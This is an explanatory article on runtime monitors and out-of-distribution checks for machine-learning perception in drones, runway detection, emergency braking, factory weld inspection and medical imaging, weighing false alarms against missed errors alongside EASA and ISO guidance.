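A safety switch treats the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor raises an alarm. The system as a whole therefore still follows the any-metric rule, and the joint image distance is one of its metrics. When an image fails, a warning light comes on and a counter shows how many images have failed in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the camera picture and decides what to do, because the team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot.

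### Twelve flights

In October 2022 the team made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. On six flights the team deliberately went outside the network's limits, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°. The team then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects to detect.

| Images | Share of detections that were correct | Share of mannequins found |
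|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 74% | 51% |
| Only those within the altitude, speed and angle limits | 96% | 87% |

Inside the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins instead of 49%, a large enough difference to show that flight conditions affected this network's performance. Torens and colleagues don't report how many labelled images the limits excluded, so the number of correct detections lost is unknown. An air taxi that seldom left its limits would gain much less from the same filter, because there would be few bad images to remove.

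A miss rate of 13% is still high for a system that protects people on the ground. The team points out that the drone could hover for a few seconds and take several images. If misses were independent, only 1.7% of people would be missed in two images, but misses are far from independent when both images show the same person in the same shadow.

The image-property check had a much smaller test than the flight-condition limits. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed about the same, but the edge value never rose above 0.01, while on the flights within the limits it never fell below 0.1. Any edge threshold between those values would separate the taped flight from the flights within the limits. The any-metric rule suits this situation because one metric was far out of range and the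 rest had barely changed. But the test covered one kind of fault on one flight, and all the flights were in good daylight. Torens and colleagues give neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate for the image check. They say that it could easily detect this simulated fault and, more cautiously, that detecting blur from the amount of edges might be feasible.

### Three monitors on new runways

Dario and colleagues used synthetic landing images from LARD, a public dataset made with Google Earth Studio. They defined the permitted conditions as a cone-shaped approach path, with limits on distance, on two angles of approach and on the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Of the 12,212 training images, 64% met those limits. They discarded the rest and trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images from 22 runways, keeping images of five more runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of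 79 other runways.

They counted an image as an error if the detector missed a runway or drew an extra box. A box was correct only if it overlapped the true runway's box by at least 70%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

Three monitors checked each image in turn, and any of them could reject it. The flight-condition monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone. The image-property monitor used the DLR team's four properties, but rejected the image if any one property fell outside its learned range. The box monitor compared the detector's last-layer values with those from correct detections in training.

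The table gives the results as shares of all test images, except in the last column.

| Monitors | Safety gain (errors rejected) | Residual hazard (errors let through) | Availability cost (correct outputs rejected) | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
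| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Flight conditions and image properties | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Flight conditions and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Image properties and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors cut undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of images. They also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of all images, or 39% of the images the detector got right.

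The three monitors halved the undetected errors, but much of that reduction came from rejecting 40.8% of the test set. Discarding the same number of images at random would have cut undetected errors to about 12.0%. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the detector was still wrong on 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without the monitors, so a pilot who received an output could trust it only slightly more.

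The image-property monitor did almost no better than chance at catching detector errors on these images. It rejected about 422 of them (19.1%), including about 91 errors, and a random selection of that size would contain about 85. The rejection rate may be high partly because the monitor learned its ranges from only 22 runways, which made the effective sample size small. The flight-condition monitor was not much better, as its rejections contained about 102 errors, against 92 expected by chance. The box monitor's rejections contained about 88 errors, against 47 expected by chance.

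An engineer can add the three monitors in any order and get the same final result, but it helps to consider what each one contributes when the other two are already running.

| Monitor added last | Extra errors caught | Extra correct outputs rejected | Correct outputs lost per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 2.6% | 10.9% | 4.2 |
| Image properties | 2.3% | 10.8% | 4.7 |
| Box | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.6 |

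By the expected-cost rule, the image-property monitor is worth adding here only if an undetected error is more than 4.7 times as bad as a lost correct output. That may well be true for a landing aircraft, but it isn't a good argument for this monitor. The images that passed the other two monitors contained 4.7 correct outputs for every error, so rejecting some of them at random would also have lost, on average, 4.7 correct outputs for each error removed.

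Dario and colleagues infer that the monitors complement each other because the combined safety gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains (9.7% against 12.7%). The monitors do behave almost independently, since exact independence would give a residual hazard of 10.0% and an availability cost of 32.2%, close to the measured 10.5% and 31.1%. But three monitors that rejected images at random would also be independent, and their gains would add up in the same way. The share of rejections that were errors is better evidence of whether a monitor detects errors.

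### Unusual images and wrong outputs

The image-property monitor looks much better on corrupted images. Dario and colleagues added five kinds of corruption to the test images at three severity levels and left the flight data unchanged. The table shows some of the results, again as shares of all images.

| Test images | Detector wrong | Image-property monitor rejects | Errors it lets through | Box monitor rejects | Errors it lets through |
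|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 17.0% | 32.6% |

In six of the fifteen tests, the image-property monitor let no errors through, but in all six it rejected at least 99.8% of the images. With light noise, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor discarded nearly all of those. It identified OOD images almost perfectly, since every noisy image differs from the training data, but it did not separate the images the detector got wrong from those it got right.

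Medium frosted blur, by contrast, nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the monitor rejected about the same share of images as when they were undamaged. This is probably because the blur moves pixels around locally and barely changes properties averaged over the whole image. Whether an edge check catches blur evidently depends on the kind of blur, so the result of the DLR tape test doesn't apply to every kind.

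In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) studied the difference between unusual inputs and wrong outputs by simulating an OOD detector that never made a mistake. They knew which test images were OOD, so the simulated detector could reject all of those and accept everything else. They tested it on two networks with 27 collections of OOD images, which included new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks.

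Even when every OOD image showed a class the network had never learned, the perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images and the detector accepts all of those images. For altered images and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many correct outputs.

One of their examples shows both problems. A network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose it receives 10,000 images of each kind and a perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened ones. The detector catches the 1,960 errors on brightened images but misses the 630 on ordinary ones, which are 24% of all errors. It also rejects 8,040 correct outputs. If an engineer instead counted moderately brightened images as in-distribution,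 the perfect detector would catch none of the errors. Guérin and colleagues argue that there is no objective place to draw this boundary.

The gap widens when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in 100 belongs to an unknown class and the network is right on 95% of the others, 10,000 inputs produce 100 errors on unknown classes and 495 on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only 17% of the 595 errors.

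Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the model errors they catch. They also improved box monitors simply by leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong. These are often outliers, so including them makes the boxes larger. Across 54 tests, leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were errors. Dario and colleagues built their box monitor this way.

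Engineers still have good reasons to check for unusual inputs. They can only count errors in conditions that somebody has tested and labelled. If nobody has tested the runway detector in heavy fog, a correct output in fog is partly luck, and discarding it is a reasonable precaution. The box monitor was also the most selective of the three on undamaged images, but it missed 94% of the errors under heavy noise, perhaps because noise distorts the internal values the monitor relies on.

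The image-property monitor's usefulness therefore depends on how often cameras fail. When added to the box monitor on undamaged images, it rejects another 4.4 correct outputs for each extra error it catches. That number would fall to 3.5 if 1% of images had heavy noise, and to 1.3 if 10% did. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare, but the monitor also rejects 19% of undamaged images, which make up nearly all of those seen in flight. Wider ranges might keep most of the benefit while rejecting fewer correct outputs, since severe faults can push a property far outside its usual range, as the tape did with the edge value. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of all three kinds still reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

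### What European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper and published Issue 02 in March 2024. The paper gives applicants an early view of what approval may require, but EASA says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

Torens and colleagues go through the objectives that concern monitoring. The applicant should:

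- define the operating conditions for which the machine learning component is designed, and capture requirements for monitoring them and for detecting OOD inputs;
- design the system to check that its inputs stay within those conditions, in both range and distribution;
- design it to check that its outputs stay within set limits on performance and confidence;
- tell the user about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act, and record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards;
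- decide whether the remaining risk calls for a separate layer of protection, and provide one if it does.

None of these objectives sets a maximum false alarm rate or miss rate, so the applicant has to derive the numbers from the particular system's safety requirements. The American standard practice ASTM F3269 describes how a monitor hands control to a backup, but Torens and colleagues say that it leaves both the thresholds and the timing of the switch to the user.

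EASA also doesn't require the any-metric rule. Its definition of the permitted conditions allows the range of one quantity to depend on another. For example, an engineer might permit a higher speed at an altitude of 50 m than at 20 m, because motion blurs nearby objects more. Applying such a limit requires checking speed and altitude together instead of setting a separate range for each.

EASA expects the protective layer to respond to an alarm by switching off the machine learning component and handing over to a backup. Torens and colleagues ask whether the component may resume once conditions return to normal. If it may not, false alarms become a serious problem. A monitor that rejects 19% of ordinary images would shut the runway detector down after about five images on average, if the images were independent. If the component may resume, it could switch on and off repeatedly. Torens and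 colleagues also suggest warning levels before the limit, which would give the pilot more time to react and a better understanding of the situation.

Researchers at DLR read the guidance as demanding. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, say supervision of environmental conditions is mandatory during operation. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, say applicants must demonstrate complete coverage of the permitted conditions, with no critical gaps. Such coverage would be hard to show for the runway detector, which was trained on only 22 of the world's runways.

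Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. A draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, extends the guidance to advanced automation. This includes operations with no human user present, where there may be no pilot to look at the camera picture when the monitor rejects an image.

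In a September briefing for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they will detect and manage drifting data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The briefing doesn't specify what error rates would be acceptable.

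## How the balance is set in road vehicles, industry and medicine

The same false alarm rate can be a nuisance in one field and lethal in another. If a monitor rejects a photograph of a weld, an inspector can look at the weld instead, but if it rejects an image from an emergency braking system's camera, there may be no time for anyone to take over. The results below come from simulators or collections of images, not from systems in everyday service.

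### An alarm that cancels the brakes

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) designed it for rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. They published the software and its complete safety argument, and they warn against using it in a real car.

If the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, two further checks follow. The main check uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the metric is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. The other check applies a set of rules to detect physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian. Either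 check can keep the car from braking by rejecting the detection, so together they work much like the any-metric rule.

The consequences of the two errors are unusual here because an alarm prevents the protective action. A false alarm on a real pedestrian stops the car from braking, while a missed detection makes it brake unnecessarily, for example when the network classifies a traffic cone as a person and the autoencoder doesn't flag it.

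Borg and colleagues treat ghost braking, in which a vehicle brakes for an object that isn't there, as a hazard in its own right. They rate missing a pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Their requirements therefore allow the system to miss a pedestrian in up to 7% of images within 50 metres, but to produce false detections in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.

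The autoencoder's threshold was set to reject about as many validation images as there were outliers (images of a cylinder). This makes the numbers of false alarms and misses about equal, because for each cylinder accepted, one pedestrian image is rejected. Cylinders appeared in 0.23% of the development images, so the false alarm rate on similar images could be no higher than about 0.23%.

Borg and colleagues then tested the system on two sets of images with simulated people and shapes that were not in the network's training data. The table covers objects within 80 metres.

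| Test set | OOD check | False detections | Images with a missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Off | 444 | 173 (0.2%) |
| Internal | On | 13 | 193 (0.2%) |
| Independent | Off | 330 | 210 (0.1%) |
| Independent | On | 23 | 2,972 (2.0%) |

The check worked very well on the internal set, where it removed 431 false detections and lost 20 pedestrian images. On the independent set, it removed 307 false detections and lost 2,762 pedestrian images, or nine for each false detection removed. Even that ratio understates the harm, because about half of the 330 false detections were children with badly placed boxes around them, for whom braking would have been correct.

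Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The three people in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably reconstructed his work clothes badly. His images may well be out-of-distribution, but the car should still brake for him.

The average hides how badly the system did on the construction worker. Within 50 metres, the system missed pedestrians in about 3% of images, well below the 7% limit. But all the additional misses were within that distance, and every pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, so the check must have rejected the construction worker in about 9% of his images there. Separate limits for each kind of pedestrian would have exposed the problem.

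SMIRK also treats an object as anomalous permanently once the check has rejected it, which protects against ghost braking. At 10 images a second, a cone could appear in up to 40 images during the four seconds before a collision. If the network misclassified it as a person every time and the autoencoder accepted 1% of the images independently, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 33%. With permanent rejection, only the first image matters and the chance is 1%. Consecutive images are far from independent, so the real benefit is smaller. The drawback is that one false alarm on a pedestrian disables emergency braking for that person, even though the check could be repeated a tenth of a second later, after the car had travelled only about two metres at top speed.

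In complete simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In 13 other scenarios with a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, it never braked, including when Borg and colleagues repeated them with small random changes. Even if those 26 runs were independent, they would be compatible with a ghost braking rate of up to 11%. The ghost braking tests also left out objects found on real roads, such as plastic bags and deer.

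### What automotive standards require

Ghost braking can happen even when every part of a car works as designed. ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise because the intended function isn't good enough. The 2022 standard includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

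As Borg and colleagues describe the process, the developer first identifies the hazards and the conditions that trigger them. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer changes the function, for example by adding a monitor. The developer then tests the known dangerous scenarios and runs further tests to find unknown ones and estimate how likely they are. The developer repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is small enough. The standard leaves each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

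The evidence for a braking monitor has to cover both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. A developer can't justify more ghost braking just because the monitor misses fewer pedestrians, since each error is a hazard with its own causes and its own chance that a driver can prevent the harm.

The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI in vehicles. It applies to safety-related systems in mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds, and addresses undesired behaviour of the whole vehicle. The final draft includes a section on metrics, measurements and threshold design, as part of deriving safety requirements. It also covers architectural measures and the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

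The trade outlet All About Industries concludes from the ISO document that no single metric or final test report can establish safety, so developers need several kinds of evidence, including runtime safeguards and monitoring in operation. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so the details may change.

### One distance for new towns and damaged images

*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a thesis project with Volvo Cars, uses a single metric. Chen and Wang trained an object detector on 32,608 street images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and measured the straight-line distance between each new image's features and those of the training images. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this measure doesn't adjust for how much each feature normally varies.

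An alarm stops the image from reaching the rest of the detector and generates a failure report. The monitor uses the detector's own features, which saves computing time, but an input that distorts those features may mislead both the detector and its monitor. SMIRK's autoencoder is a separate network, so it is less exposed to this problem.

Chen and Wang chose the threshold by looking at a histogram of distances:

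| Images | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| One simulated town from the training data | 180 to 200 |
| Other simulated towns | 220 to 260 |
| Unrelated photographs, such as animals | 260 to 280 |

The chosen threshold of about 240 falls in the middle of the range of distances for images from other towns. If those distances were spread evenly, a car that drove from one town to another would trigger alarms on about half its images. A threshold of 260 would accept the images from other towns and still catch most of the unrelated photographs.

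But a threshold of 260 would also accept images the detector couldn't handle. Chen and Wang added increasing amounts of noise to the street images and tested those with distances between 235 and 245. The average overlap between detected and true objects was 2.8%. Removing the images the monitor flagged raised the average to 3.5%. They report this as a 24.6% improvement, but the detector was nearly useless on the accepted images too.

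A clean image of a new town and a badly damaged image of a familiar one can therefore have the same distance, even though the right response may differ. This is a good argument for a second metric. An engineer could reject the damaged images with a noise or blur check and loosen the distance threshold to accept new towns. Chen and Wang don't report miss or false alarm rates, so their results don't show how much this would help. They warn that a strict threshold can filter out ordinary variation that a car needs to handle.

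### Dirty cameras on farm machines

A tractor's camera must work in dust, mud and low sun. In *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality*, Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2024) developed a monitor that estimates how confidently a camera can perform a given detection task. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the monitor can alert the operator or trigger a protective action. Because it compares one confidence value with one threshold, it works like a merged score rather than the any-metric rule.

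The first version distinguished safe from unsafe conditions with a validation accuracy of about 90%. In *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2025) tested a later version on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed. Its accuracy was between 97.6% and 98.9%, so it misjudged between about 18 and 38 images.

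Accuracy doesn't show whether the 38 errors were false alarms or missed detections. Suppose a fifth of the images were clear and safe, and the rest unsafe. The false alarm rate would be 12% if all the errors were false alarms, whereas if all were missed detections, the miss rate would be 3% and there would be no false alarms. Most images on a working day should be safe, so a farmer would quickly notice the difference.

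A slow farm machine in an empty field can stop more safely than a car on a motorway, because there is usually nobody to run into it. A false alarm then wastes working time, so the image check can be stricter. But if the machine stops whenever another tractor raises dust, it won't harvest much.

### Weld inspection at a car factory

At a Renault plant, an operator looks at photographs of every weld on a rear axle and classifies it as compliant, non-compliant or unknown. Nearly all the welds are good, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Renault therefore started a project in which a machine learning model makes a preliminary classification. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) developed a monitor for that model in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*.

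Their general design can check a model's inputs, internal states and outputs on three timescales. The first check detects an output that is currently outside its limits. The second looks at the recent past for patterns such as an output that keeps swinging up and down. The third extends the current trend to see whether it will soon cross a limit. A separate controller combines the monitor's result with the model's output according to rules for the particular application.

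Looking beyond the present matters because well-designed industrial systems don't let one component's error cause an accident. A single wrong prediction is therefore tolerable, but the longer a model stays wrong, the more likely it is that another failure will coincide with it. That tolerance also gives the designer some freedom to wait for confirmation before acting on an alarm.

For the welds, Kaakai and Raffi had built only the present-time checks, which require both brightness and blur to stay within limits. They altered images by increasing amounts and set the limits where the model's performance dropped sharply, instead of using the range or quantile rules. A rare but harmless brightness level therefore doesn't trigger an alarm just because the training set contained few examples of it. The method works only for faults that engineers can imitate, and it still needs labelled welds to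 measure the model's performance.

LNE, a French testing and certification body, evaluated the checks on 11,000 randomly selected images. An alarm counted as correct if the image had medium or heavy damage, and as false if the damage was slight or absent.

| Damage | Misses | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 10% | 68% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 4% | 68% |
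| Too dark | 1% | 79% |
| Too bright | 0% | 75% |

The false alarm rates depend on how many images were damaged. If half were, as would be the case if all four levels of damage were equally common, the checks raised false alarms on 26% to 45% of acceptable images. At these rates, fewer than 4% of darkness alarms would be real in a factory where only one image in 100 was too dark.

Kaakai and Raffi rate the results on missed detections as good or very good and say that false alarms need to be reduced. They accept having more false alarms than misses because passing a bad weld is much worse than questioning a good one. But LNE measured whether the monitor recognised damaged images, not whether it caught wrong verdicts on the welds.

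False alarms do fairly little harm here, because an operator can inspect the weld just as before the project. At worst, the factory loses the benefit of the model. But many false alarms would bring back the problem Renault wanted to solve, operators having to inspect one good weld after another.

### Scans that change gradually

A hospital can use an input check to look for individual scans that are unsuitable for an imaging model, perhaps because they show the wrong part of the body. If all the scans change slightly, as may happen after a scanner update, a drift monitor is the tool for detecting it.

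Hodge and colleagues describe work by Zamzmi and colleagues, who monitor medical images with control charts, a method from factory quality control. To measure how much images differ from a reference, they use the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors. The charts plot these metrics over time and alert the user when the metrics move outside their expected variation.

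A conventional control chart has limits three standard deviations above and below the average. If the plotted values are normally distributed, 0.27% of them, or one in 370, fall outside the limits by chance. If either of two independent charts can trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to one in 185.

The meaning of that rate depends on what each point represents. Suppose a hospital takes 200 scans a day. The monitor raises about one false alarm a day if every scan is a point on both charts, but only about one every six months if each point is a daily average.

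Averages are also much better at revealing small changes. Suppose a scanner update shifts one metric by 0.3 standard deviations. Alarms on the chart of single scans would rise from 1.1 a day to 1.3, too small a change to notice. The average of 200 independent scans varies only a fourteenth as much as a single scan, so the daily chart would have an 89% chance of detecting the shift on the first full day.

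The daily chart is useless for detecting a single bad scan, though. One scan 10 standard deviations out moves the average by only 0.05, which is below the limit of 0.21. A hospital that wants to detect both single bad scans and drift needs both charts, with separate limits and responses. A radiologist can read a single flagged scan without the model, but after a drift alarm somebody has to find out what changed and whether the model still works.

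A drift alarm can correctly detect a shift that does no harm. Hodge and colleagues note that a shift may even be beneficial, for example if it gives a minority group more weight in a medical system's training data. A hospital therefore needs to compare the model's results with confirmed diagnoses before deciding whether to switch the model off. Those diagnoses may take weeks, so input metrics are useful as an early warning.

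Medical regulation continues after a product goes on sale. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices in use, and to report statistically significant increases in certain kinds of incident. In the United States, manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. The Food and Drug Administration can also approve planned changes to an AI model in advance, so that manufacturers can retrain it within set limits without applying again each time. None of these rules sets a false alarm rate for an input monitor. The manufacturer has to derive one from the harm that a wrong result or a delayed reading could do.

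### What happens after the alarm

| Monitor | Tested on | Cost of a false alarm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Simulated drives and images | The car may hit a pedestrian | An attentive driver |
| Feature distance, Volvo Cars project | Simulated images and unrelated photographs | The car loses object detection for that image | Driver or other sensors, if available |
| Image quality, farm machines | Collected images | Lost working time | Operator takes over or machine stops |
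| Weld inspection | Weld images | An extra inspection | Human inspector |
| Medical control charts | Medical images | A delayed reading or an investigation | Radiologist reads the scan |

The weld and hospital monitors can tolerate more false alarms than SMIRK because people already do the same job, whereas SMIRK's fallback is a driver who has failed to brake with a collision less than four seconds away. Adding another metric that can cancel SMIRK's braking would reduce ghost braking further, but it could also leave more people unprotected. A false alarm would be far less dangerous if it only warned the driver.

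Hodge and colleagues argue that the safest trade-off need not have the highest recall, or detection rate. They consider a low miss rate more important than a high AUROC, but warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. False alarms pose a more direct danger in SMIRK, where a stricter autoencoder threshold would reject more cones but also more construction workers.

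They also argue that no single performance measure is likely to be sufficient, and that engineers still lack a systematic way to combine several. These measures are for judging data, models and monitors, and differ from the metrics a monitor computes for each input. The two problems are connected, because nobody can say which combination of input metrics is best without an agreed way to weigh a missed pedestrian against a needless stop.

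They advise setting numerical targets for both kinds of error when specifying the system, before anyone builds the monitor. They also want monitors to ignore differences that don't matter to the task. In their example, a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should keep working under a black ceiling, but a general OOD detector may raise an alarm on every image.
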